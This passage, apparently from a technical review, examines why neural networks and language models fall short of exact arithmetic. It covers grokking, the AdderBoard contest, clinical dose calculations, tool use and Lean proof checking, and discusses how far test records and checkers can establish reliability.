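The network also rarely trains on the case. Quirke and colleagues used batches of 64 examples, so a case this rare would appear about once in 780 steps, or 50 times in a run of 40,000. Meanwhile, weight decay, a common training setting, shrinks all weights slightly at every step, including those that only the rare case uses. If the trainers raise the case's share to 1 in 100 examples, it adds 500 times as much to the loss and appears in about half of all batches.

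A low enough average loss over all inputs would rule out such failures. When a network picks a wrong answer, the right one has a probability of at most one half, so the loss on that input is at least 0.69. An average loss of 10⁻⁸ would therefore allow at most one error in 69 million inputs. But researchers measure the loss on a sample, and if the sample contains no long carries, the loss can be that low even if the network gets every long carry wrong.

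### Ten parameters by hand and 62 by training

Papailiopoulos maintains AdderBoard, a public contest to build the smallest transformer that adds two ten-digit numbers with at least 99% accuracy. Entrants can set the weights by hand or train them with any general-purpose method. The network must produce the digits one at a time, and the surrounding code may not do any of the arithmetic. The contest began after two AI coding agents, given the same prompt, trained networks with 6,080 and 1,644 parameters.

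In the April 2026 listing, the smallest hand-set network has 10 parameters and the smallest trained one has 62. Both passed every test. *MicroAdder* (Zarechnev, 2026) describes a trained network with 57 parameters that also passed every test but isn't in that listing.

These totals understate how much information the networks contain. Under the contest's rules, a weight that appears in several places counts once, and fixed formulas for encoding positions don't count at all. The smallest designs exploit these rules. Zarechnev's network places the ten digits along an arc of a circle, which takes three parameters instead of 20, and uses one small matrix for three jobs.

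The hand-set networks prove that very few parameters can represent addition, whether or not training would find their values. The gap between 10 and 62 parameters is a rough measure of how hard the search is, because someone may still train a smaller network. People have also done part of the search themselves. Zarechnev examined each trained network for weights that had become redundant or nearly equal, built that pattern into the next design and trained again from scratch.

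Some hand-set designs depend on very precise arithmetic. In a 36-parameter entry, attention weights fall by a factor of ten from one position to the next. The carry potential, which language models seem to estimate with noise in long addition, uses the same weighting. With ten-digit numbers, the potential can come within about one part in ten billion of the point where the carry changes. Ordinary 32-bit numbers can't represent a difference that small next to 1, and the entry uses 64-bit ones.

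For the trained networks, changing the training examples helped most. Zarechnev started training with 80% of the sums heavy in carries, then reduced that share to zero on a fixed schedule. A 74-parameter network then succeeded with all three random seeds he tried. Under an earlier scheme with 30% carry-heavy sums, a 75-parameter network had succeeded with only about one seed in ten. The earlier scheme also removed the carry-heavy sums as soon as accuracy rose, which made accuracy fall again, so the larger share may not fully explain the improvement.

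Every entry is tested on 10,000 random sums and ten chosen edge cases, including the longest possible carries. There is only about a one in five chance that any of the random sums includes a carry that passes through five or more columns, so most of the evidence about long carries comes from the ten chosen cases.

### Grokking and the cost of memorising

Some networks first memorise their training examples and learn a general procedure only much later. Accuracy on the training examples reaches 100%, while accuracy on new examples stays low, sometimes for thousands of steps, before rising sharply. This is called grokking, and the modular addition networks also showed it.

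Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain the delay as a competition between two circuits, one that memorises and one that generalises. Training with weight decay in effect minimises

average prediction loss + (α/2) × (sum of squared weights)

where α sets the strength of the decay. Once a network gets all its training examples right, it can still lower the prediction loss by making its logits larger, but this usually takes larger weights, which raise the other term. Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits from small weights. Training gradually shifts weight towards the more efficient circuit. Grokking happens if the general circuit is more efficient but slower to learn. In a simple simulation, removing either condition removed the delayed jump.

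A general circuit becomes more efficient than a memorising one once the training set passes a critical size. The memorising circuit has to store each new example, so it needs larger weights as the training set grows. The general circuit already handles the new examples and needs no change.

This led to predictions about modular addition with modulus 113, where there are 12,769 possible pairs:

- **Cost.** Networks trained on random answers, which they can only memorise, should need larger weights as the training set grows. Networks that use the general circuit should not.
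- **Reversal.** A network that has already generalised should go back to memorising if it continues training on too few examples. Varma and colleagues call this ungrokking.
- **A sharp threshold.** The reversal should set in abruptly as the number of examples falls, at a point that doesn't depend on the strength of the weight decay.
- **A mixture.** Near the critical number, a network might end up with both circuits at similar strength and generalise only partly.

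The experiments confirmed all four. After further training on a small subset of the pairs, networks that had perfect accuracy on every pair fell to nearly zero accuracy on the pairs left out. Networks trained with different strengths of weight decay fell at almost the same point. The mixture was harder to find. Of 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 training pairs, at least six ended with partial accuracy, and one settled at 83%.

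Ungrokking shows that a network can lose an exact procedure even when every new training example is correct and familiar. With the smaller training set, training no longer favours the general procedure. A network with both a memorising and a general circuit is also approximate in a different way from one with noisy carries or diluted averages, because its errors come from memorised answers that outweigh a correct calculation.

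### Does weight size cause grokking?

The main weakness of this account is its reliance on weight decay. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that grokking can happen without it, though more slowly. They suggest that gradient descent may itself favour efficient circuits, with weight decay adding to the effect. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) cites modular addition networks that grokked without weight decay while their weights grew, and concludes that weights need not shrink for grokking to occur. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026), by contrast, networks with different activation functions generalised at the same average weight size and differed only in how quickly they reached it.

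Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, tested this by intervention. They measured the overall size of the weights at which a network normally groks, then held the weights of new networks at a fixed multiple ρ of that size throughout training. The networks grokked at every size between 0.85 and 1.15 times the normal one, but the time it took grew as

time ∝ exp(7.5ρ)

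Holding the weights 10% above the normal size therefore roughly doubled the wait before grokking. In these networks, weight size controlled when grokking happened but not whether it did. A researcher who stops training early could easily mistake a long delay for a permanent failure. The effect changed when the researchers added layer normalisation, which rescales vectors inside the network and is standard in transformers, so the formula may be of little use for language models.

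The same caution applies to experiments with little data. In *When Data Falls Short*, Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025) trained networks on 20% of the pairs for modulus 107, about 2,300 examples, and saw no grokking. When they also trained the network to match the output probabilities of one that had already grokked with modulus 113, it generalised quickly, even without weight decay and while its weights grew. They treat this as evidence against explanations based on weight size. But their networks without weight decay generalised only when they were also trained to match the grokked network. The 2,300 examples may not be below the critical number either, since some of Varma and colleagues' networks generalised from fewer pairs after millions of passes through the data.

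However, more training does not guarantee that a network will learn an exact algorithm. *Too Big to Think* (2025) trained a network with 10.6 million parameters on sums and differences for 1.5 million steps, leaving out problems that combined the digits 5 and 7. The network was about 98% accurate on familiar problems but got all 40 of the omitted ones wrong. The paper suggests that large networks can get stuck memorising.

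Weight decay also has a useful range. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) trained networks with 12,000 parameters to add modulo 10, using 80% of the 100 possible pairs:

| Weight decay | Runs that grokked | Average best accuracy on unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 42% |
| 0.01 | 27% | 40% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 82% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 2% |

These accuracies are coarse because they come from only 20 unseen pairs, but the difference between 27% and 90% is large. Depending on one setting, the same network can appear almost unable to learn the task or nearly reliable at it.

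### Learning from the steps

Sums with long carries are rare, but the school method solves them using steps that are common. Each column has only 200 possible combinations of two digits and an incoming carry, and with random digits each combination appears in roughly one column in 200. A network that learns the steps therefore gets many examples of each one.

Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026), in *Differentiable Exact Learning*, trained small recurrent networks this way. Each network moves around a grid of symbols, reading one cell and writing one symbol at each step. The training data recorded what an expert program read, wrote and did, but not its internal state, so the network had to learn when to remember a carry. After training on 250 recordings of decimal sums with at most three digits, the network added numbers of up to 5,000 digits, the longest tested, with every step correct.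 The tests included numbers made of one repeated digit because an earlier network, the Neural GPU, had done well on random numbers but failed on those.

The researchers also turned the trained networks into exact algorithms. In one version, the network computes probabilities for its next state, symbol and move. Replacing each set of probabilities with its most likely option leaves a small table of rules. They proved that this table follows the expert's procedure on inputs of any length. The proof for the original network, whose internal numbers are inexact, needs extra assumptions about stability, which they checked by experiment.

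Transformers have gained much less from similar help. According to Papazov and colleagues, writing out intermediate steps, special position encodings and changes of format let transformers add numbers two to seven times as long as those in training, but accuracy falls quickly beyond that. The grid explains part of the difference, because the recurrent network always reads the cell in front of it, while a transformer has to find the right digit among more digits as the numbers get longer.

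### Larger language models

Increasing a model's size by itself seems to make an approximate procedure less noisy without replacing it. In Baeumel and colleagues' tests of Gemma 2, the larger model made fewer errors than the smaller one, but its errors were still concentrated in sums where the tens digits add up to 9.

Progress of this sort never quite reaches exactness. In the noise model of long addition, halving the noise halves the errors. It predicts that Qwen3-4B gets 4% of digits wrong, and reducing that to one in a million would require cutting the noise by a factor of 40,000. A procedure with a fixed safety margin improves much faster, because its errors almost vanish once the noise is well below the margin.

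Kruthoff found signs of a cleaner procedure, the small networks' carrying method, in three language models with 7 billion parameters, but calls the evidence only suggestive. Quirke and colleagues, citing the study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, say that large commercial models add with mixed methods that differ from those in the team's own specialised networks. Neither source shows how the strongest models of 2026 add.

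The way models represent numbers changes surprisingly little with size. Fu and colleagues examined models with between 124 million and 671 billion parameters, and simple probes could read a number's remainder after division by 2, 5 or 10 almost perfectly in all of them. The shared pattern comes partly from ordinary text. To find out which features of the text matter, the researchers trained models with 300 million parameters on altered versions of the same data. They scored the probes for the last digit from 0 (chance) to 100 (perfect):

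| Training text | Score |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 85.4 |
| At most eight numbers in each passage | 77.2 |
| One number in each passage | 45.0 |
| Numbers swapped between passages | 28.8 |
| Each number replaced by a random one | about 0 |

Models therefore learn about last digits from the words around a number and from other numbers nearby, and this helps them learn addition later. When Fu and colleagues trained the models further on addition, the one that had seen unaltered text learned much faster than the one that had seen random numbers.

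The representation emerged gradually, without the sudden jump seen in grokking. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining* (2025) found that language models keep reorganising internally after their loss has levelled off, but describes the change as "smarter memorization", in which examples share more of their processing. Neither finding shows a switch to an exact algorithm. A good representation of last digits doesn't determine how a model handles carries, so models that represent numbers similarly can still differ in accuracy.

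The order in which a model writes digits can change which procedures are available to it. If it writes the units first, it can work out each carry from the column it has just finished. For example, if that column contained 4 and 5, a written 9 means there is no carry into the next column, and a written 0 means there is one. The model never has to look back more than one column, however far a carry travels. But it doesn't have to use this shortcut. Zarechnev's networks wrote the units first, and long carries were still the hardest cases in training.

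Written reasoning offers the same advantage with the usual order of digits, since a model can write down every carry before answering. This replaces one long calculation with many short ones, each common enough to learn well. The model still has to copy the right digits at each step, and small error rates add up. Further training can improve the written method, as it apparently did in the Olmo-3-7B models that Dalton tested.

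Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct results, removes common errors more easily than rare ones. If a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, always failing on one case in 50,000 lowers the average reward by only 0.00002. Papazov and colleagues cite a 1967 theorem by Gold that no learning method can identify every computable function from inputs and answers alone, and they argue that the same holds for rewards based only on the final answer. The theorem covers all computable functions at once, so it doesn't rule out learning addition this way. But when the reward depends only on the final answer, an exact method gets the same reward as one that happens to work on the training problems.

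## Tasks that must be exactly right

A user who sees only a network's final answers can't tell an exact method from one that usually works until an error turns up. A small error may not matter in a rough budget, but in a drug dose, a set of accounts or a proof, it can do as much damage as a large one, and people are less likely to notice it.

### Errors that look right

Doctors adjust the doses of many drugs to how well the patient's kidneys clear the blood. A common estimate, the Cockcroft–Gault formula, uses creatinine, a waste product that laboratories measure in blood:

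clearance (mL per minute) = (140 − age) × weight in kg / (72 × creatinine in mg/dL), multiplied by 0.85 for women

Take a 70-year-old woman who weighs 60 kg and has a creatinine level of 134 µmol/L, which is 1.52 mg/dL. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *From Scores to Steps*, describe two mistakes that language models can make in such a calculation:

| Mistake | Estimated clearance |
|---|---|
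| None | 33 |
| Entering 134 as if it were already in mg/dL | 0.4 |
| Leaving out the factor of 0.85 | 38 |

A doctor would probably question a clearance of 0.4, because it would mean that her kidneys had almost stopped working, but 38 looks believable. If a drug's dose was supposed to be halved below 35, she would get twice the intended dose.

Checks that ignore the size of an answer can catch some near misses. Casting out nines, an old bookkeeping method, compares remainders after division by 9. If a model gets one digit of a sum wrong by one, the total changes by a power of ten (1, 10, 100 and so on), which is never divisible by 9, so the check catches the error. But it misses a misaligned number if the addition is otherwise right. Moving a number A one place to the left turns it into 10A, which adds 9A to the total and leaves the remainder unchanged. A rough check of size would usually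 catch that error, because the total is far too large. Someone who knows which errors a network tends to make can therefore choose checks that catch them.

### What a clean test record can show

Suppose a system answers n test questions without a mistake. If its true error rate is p and its errors are independent, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on the error rate, with 95% confidence:

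(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

A system with a higher error rate would make at least one mistake in more than 95% of such tests.

| Correct answers in a row | Upper limit on the error rate | Possible errors in a million uses | Upper limit for a type of input that makes up 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 3,300 | 300 | 26% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 330,000 | 3 | 0.3% |

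The values in the last column are much higher because 10,000 random tests include only about ten inputs of that type. One mistake in testing also raises the overall limit from about 3/n to about 4.7/n.

The limit applies only to inputs like those in the test. If the 10-weight network passed a test of 10,000 random pairs, the tester would correctly conclude that it fails on fewer than 1 in 3,300 such pairs, but would learn very little about how often it fails on pairs of nearly equal numbers.

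### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

People who rely on a system also need it to be right every time they ask. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, 2026) tested this with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The researchers asked 18 models each question several times, without tools.

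The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When one success in four tries was enough, they scored 100%. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants in a group, their scores averaged 85.8% and ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%.

Some decline is unavoidable, because small error rates add up. A model that is right 97% of the time, independently on each try, gives four right answers in a row only 89% of the time. Still, the results show that the best models could solve these problems but not reliably.

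Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries, so the scores don't measure how often models fail on easy questions in general. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and only 12 of the 544 questions tested ordinary arithmetic.

### Grading each step of a clinical calculation

Calculations from patient notes are closer to the tasks in this reference. In MedCalc-Bench, a standard test, models read a note and apply one of 55 medical calculators. The original scoring accepted numerical answers within 5% of the correct value. If a model misread the age of the woman above as 67, her estimated clearance would rise by 4.3%, and the answer would still count as correct.

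Wang and colleagues removed 108 faulty cases, which left 940, and graded four steps of each answer: the formula, the values taken from the note, the arithmetic and the final result. An answer counted as correct only if all four steps were right. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 62.7% under the old scoring to 43.6%.

Some of its answers reached the right number through faulty working, so the 19% figure isn't the share of near misses. The grader was also a language model, although on a sample of 46 questions it agreed with experts more closely than non-experts did.

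The researchers sorted the mistakes into eight types. Two of them, arithmetic errors and rounding errors, are failures of calculation in the narrow sense. The other six are:

- choosing or remembering the wrong formula
- taking the wrong value from the note
- misjudging what a finding means, such as treating "trace ascites" (a little fluid in the abdomen) as none
- calculating without a required value
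- skipping an adjustment for sex, age or a similar factor
- failing to convert a unit

A perfect calculator would not prevent these six if the model still chose the formula and supplied the numbers.

### Handing the arithmetic to a tool

Many AI systems can call a calculator or write and run a short program. In the Google addition study by Bie and colleagues, the one system that stayed accurate on long numbers was a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that usually added them with a short Python script. Python adds whole numbers exactly, but the model still made some errors because it either did not use the tool or miscopied the result.

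Engineers can remove both causes by having ordinary software call the tool every time and deliver the result itself. Zhong, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes*, built a system of this kind:

1. GPT-5.5 writes a Python program for each medical calculator, based on published rules.
2. A smaller model, Qwen3-8B, reads the patient's note and fills in a fixed form with the values the program needs.
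3. The program calculates the answer.

On 1,100 cases from a corrected version of MedCalc-Bench, the system got 86.7% right. The best approach that gave a model one worked example and no other help got 62.7%. Zhong and colleagues attribute the system's 146 errors mainly to extracting clinical information and to the answer format the test requires.

Qwen3-8B extracted 97.5% of the required values correctly. The calculators need about six values on average, so if errors were independent, all six would be right about 86% of the time. This is close to the system's accuracy, but the match is only suggestive, since a wrong value doesn't always change the answer and some errors had other causes.

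The programs can also be wrong. Zhong and colleagues checked each one on eight random examples and acknowledge that these may not cover every branch or boundary. Even eight correct answers on fresh examples would be consistent with an error rate of up to 31%. The evidence here is weaker because GPT-5.5 could revise a program up to four times using the same eight examples.

Tools can lower accuracy on some tasks. Wang and colleagues built a system that looks up the formula and runs code, and compared it with showing GPT-4o one worked example. The system raised accuracy on formula questions from 54.2% to 64.4%, but lowered it from 62.2% to 51.0% on questions that assign points according to clinical rules. The researchers suggest that the worked example had shown the model how to turn a patient's note into a score, which the formula alone did not.

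One example of a wrong value is yesterday's creatinine level used in place of today's. This resembles the switch task, in which a network has to find the latest "write" and ignore older ones. Nobody has shown that the same weakness causes the errors in both cases, but exact arithmetic would not fix either.

### What a proof checker adds

A proof can fail because of one wrong symbol. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts on unsolved math problems* (2026), OpenAI released an internal model's results on 372 problems on October 6, 2026. The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error that broke an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, with changes that included repaired proofs and corrected statements.

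About 45% of the manuscripts came with code for Lean, a programming language and proof checker. A formal proof spells out every step down to the basic rules of logic, and Lean accepts it only if each step follows. Lean would therefore reject a proof if a sign error broke one of its steps.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, points out that none of the three withdrawn manuscripts had Lean code. The way Lean works is better evidence that the checker helped. The missing code is weak evidence by itself, because more than half of all the manuscripts had no code either and the three withdrawn ones shared a single error.

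A successful check leaves open whether the code states the theorem that people care about. Xena gives an attempt at Fermat's Last Theorem as an example:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

In Lean, the natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 makes the statement false. Lean accepts it as well-formed but would reject any proof of it. A true statement weaker than the intended one is harder to catch, because it can have a valid proof. Of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. The code for a paper on Lech's conjecture, an open problem since 1960, for example, proves one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI had not said that the code covered the main results.

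Comparing the statements can take a lot of work. The company Axiom used AI to produce a checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, and the theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The Xena post says its writer had not met anyone who had carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases in the classification. The strongest evidence that the statement is right is that the proof worked, since an error in the definitions would probably have made the theorem false.

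People also need to confirm that the check took place and that the proof assumes nothing extra. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* advises readers to confirm that the code compiles and uses only Lean's standard axioms, since an added axiom could assume the result. The checker itself can also have faults. Lean's developers (2026) fixed one in July that could have let a malicious program get a false statement accepted as proved.

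### Does the network's own method still matter?

If a checker is exact, every answer it accepts is right, however the answer was produced. Suppose a network finds a correct proof in one attempt out of ten. If the checker rejects every wrong proof, the network needs ten attempts on average to produce one that is accepted. On this view, an approximate network may take longer to produce an accepted answer, but that answer is still right.

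The result is very different if the checker sometimes accepts wrong answers. If the network is right with probability q and the checker accepts every right answer and a share f of the wrong ones, the share of accepted answers that are wrong is

(1 − q)f / (q + (1 − q)f)

Suppose 10% of a network's answers are right and a checker accepts all of those. With an exact checker, none of the accepted answers are wrong. If the checker also accepts 1% of the wrong answers, 8% of the accepted answers are wrong. With a plausibility check that accepts half of the wrong answers, that figure rises to 82%. Near misses are more likely to pass such a check, so a network that mostly makes them needs a stricter checker than one that makes absurd mistakes.

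Exact checking has become much more practical. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about packing spheres, took around 20 years of human work, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). In 2026, Anthropic's AI produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) describes using AI and Lean to check research papers and gives instructions for other mathematicians.

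The approach also works for software. de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, reports that a general-purpose AI rewrote the compression library zlib in Lean and proved the code correct for every possible input, whereas a test of any size could only have bounded its error rate.

Bie and colleagues accept that tools could probably fix the addition errors they found. But they argue that today's models have other weaknesses that nobody can fully anticipate, so fixing each one after it appears is not a promising way to build reliable general-purpose systems. A calculator helps only if a person or the model recognises that the task needs one.

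The case for relying on tools is strong when people can state a task precisely and check the result, as in arithmetic and formal proof. It is weaker for patient notes, because no proof checker can decide whether "trace ascites" in a note should count towards a score. An exact tool may also be impractical, as the full collision-avoidance table was for older aircraft computers. Even when a tool does the calculation, the network may have to find the latest value in a long record or copy a 50-digit result, and these steps must be exact too.
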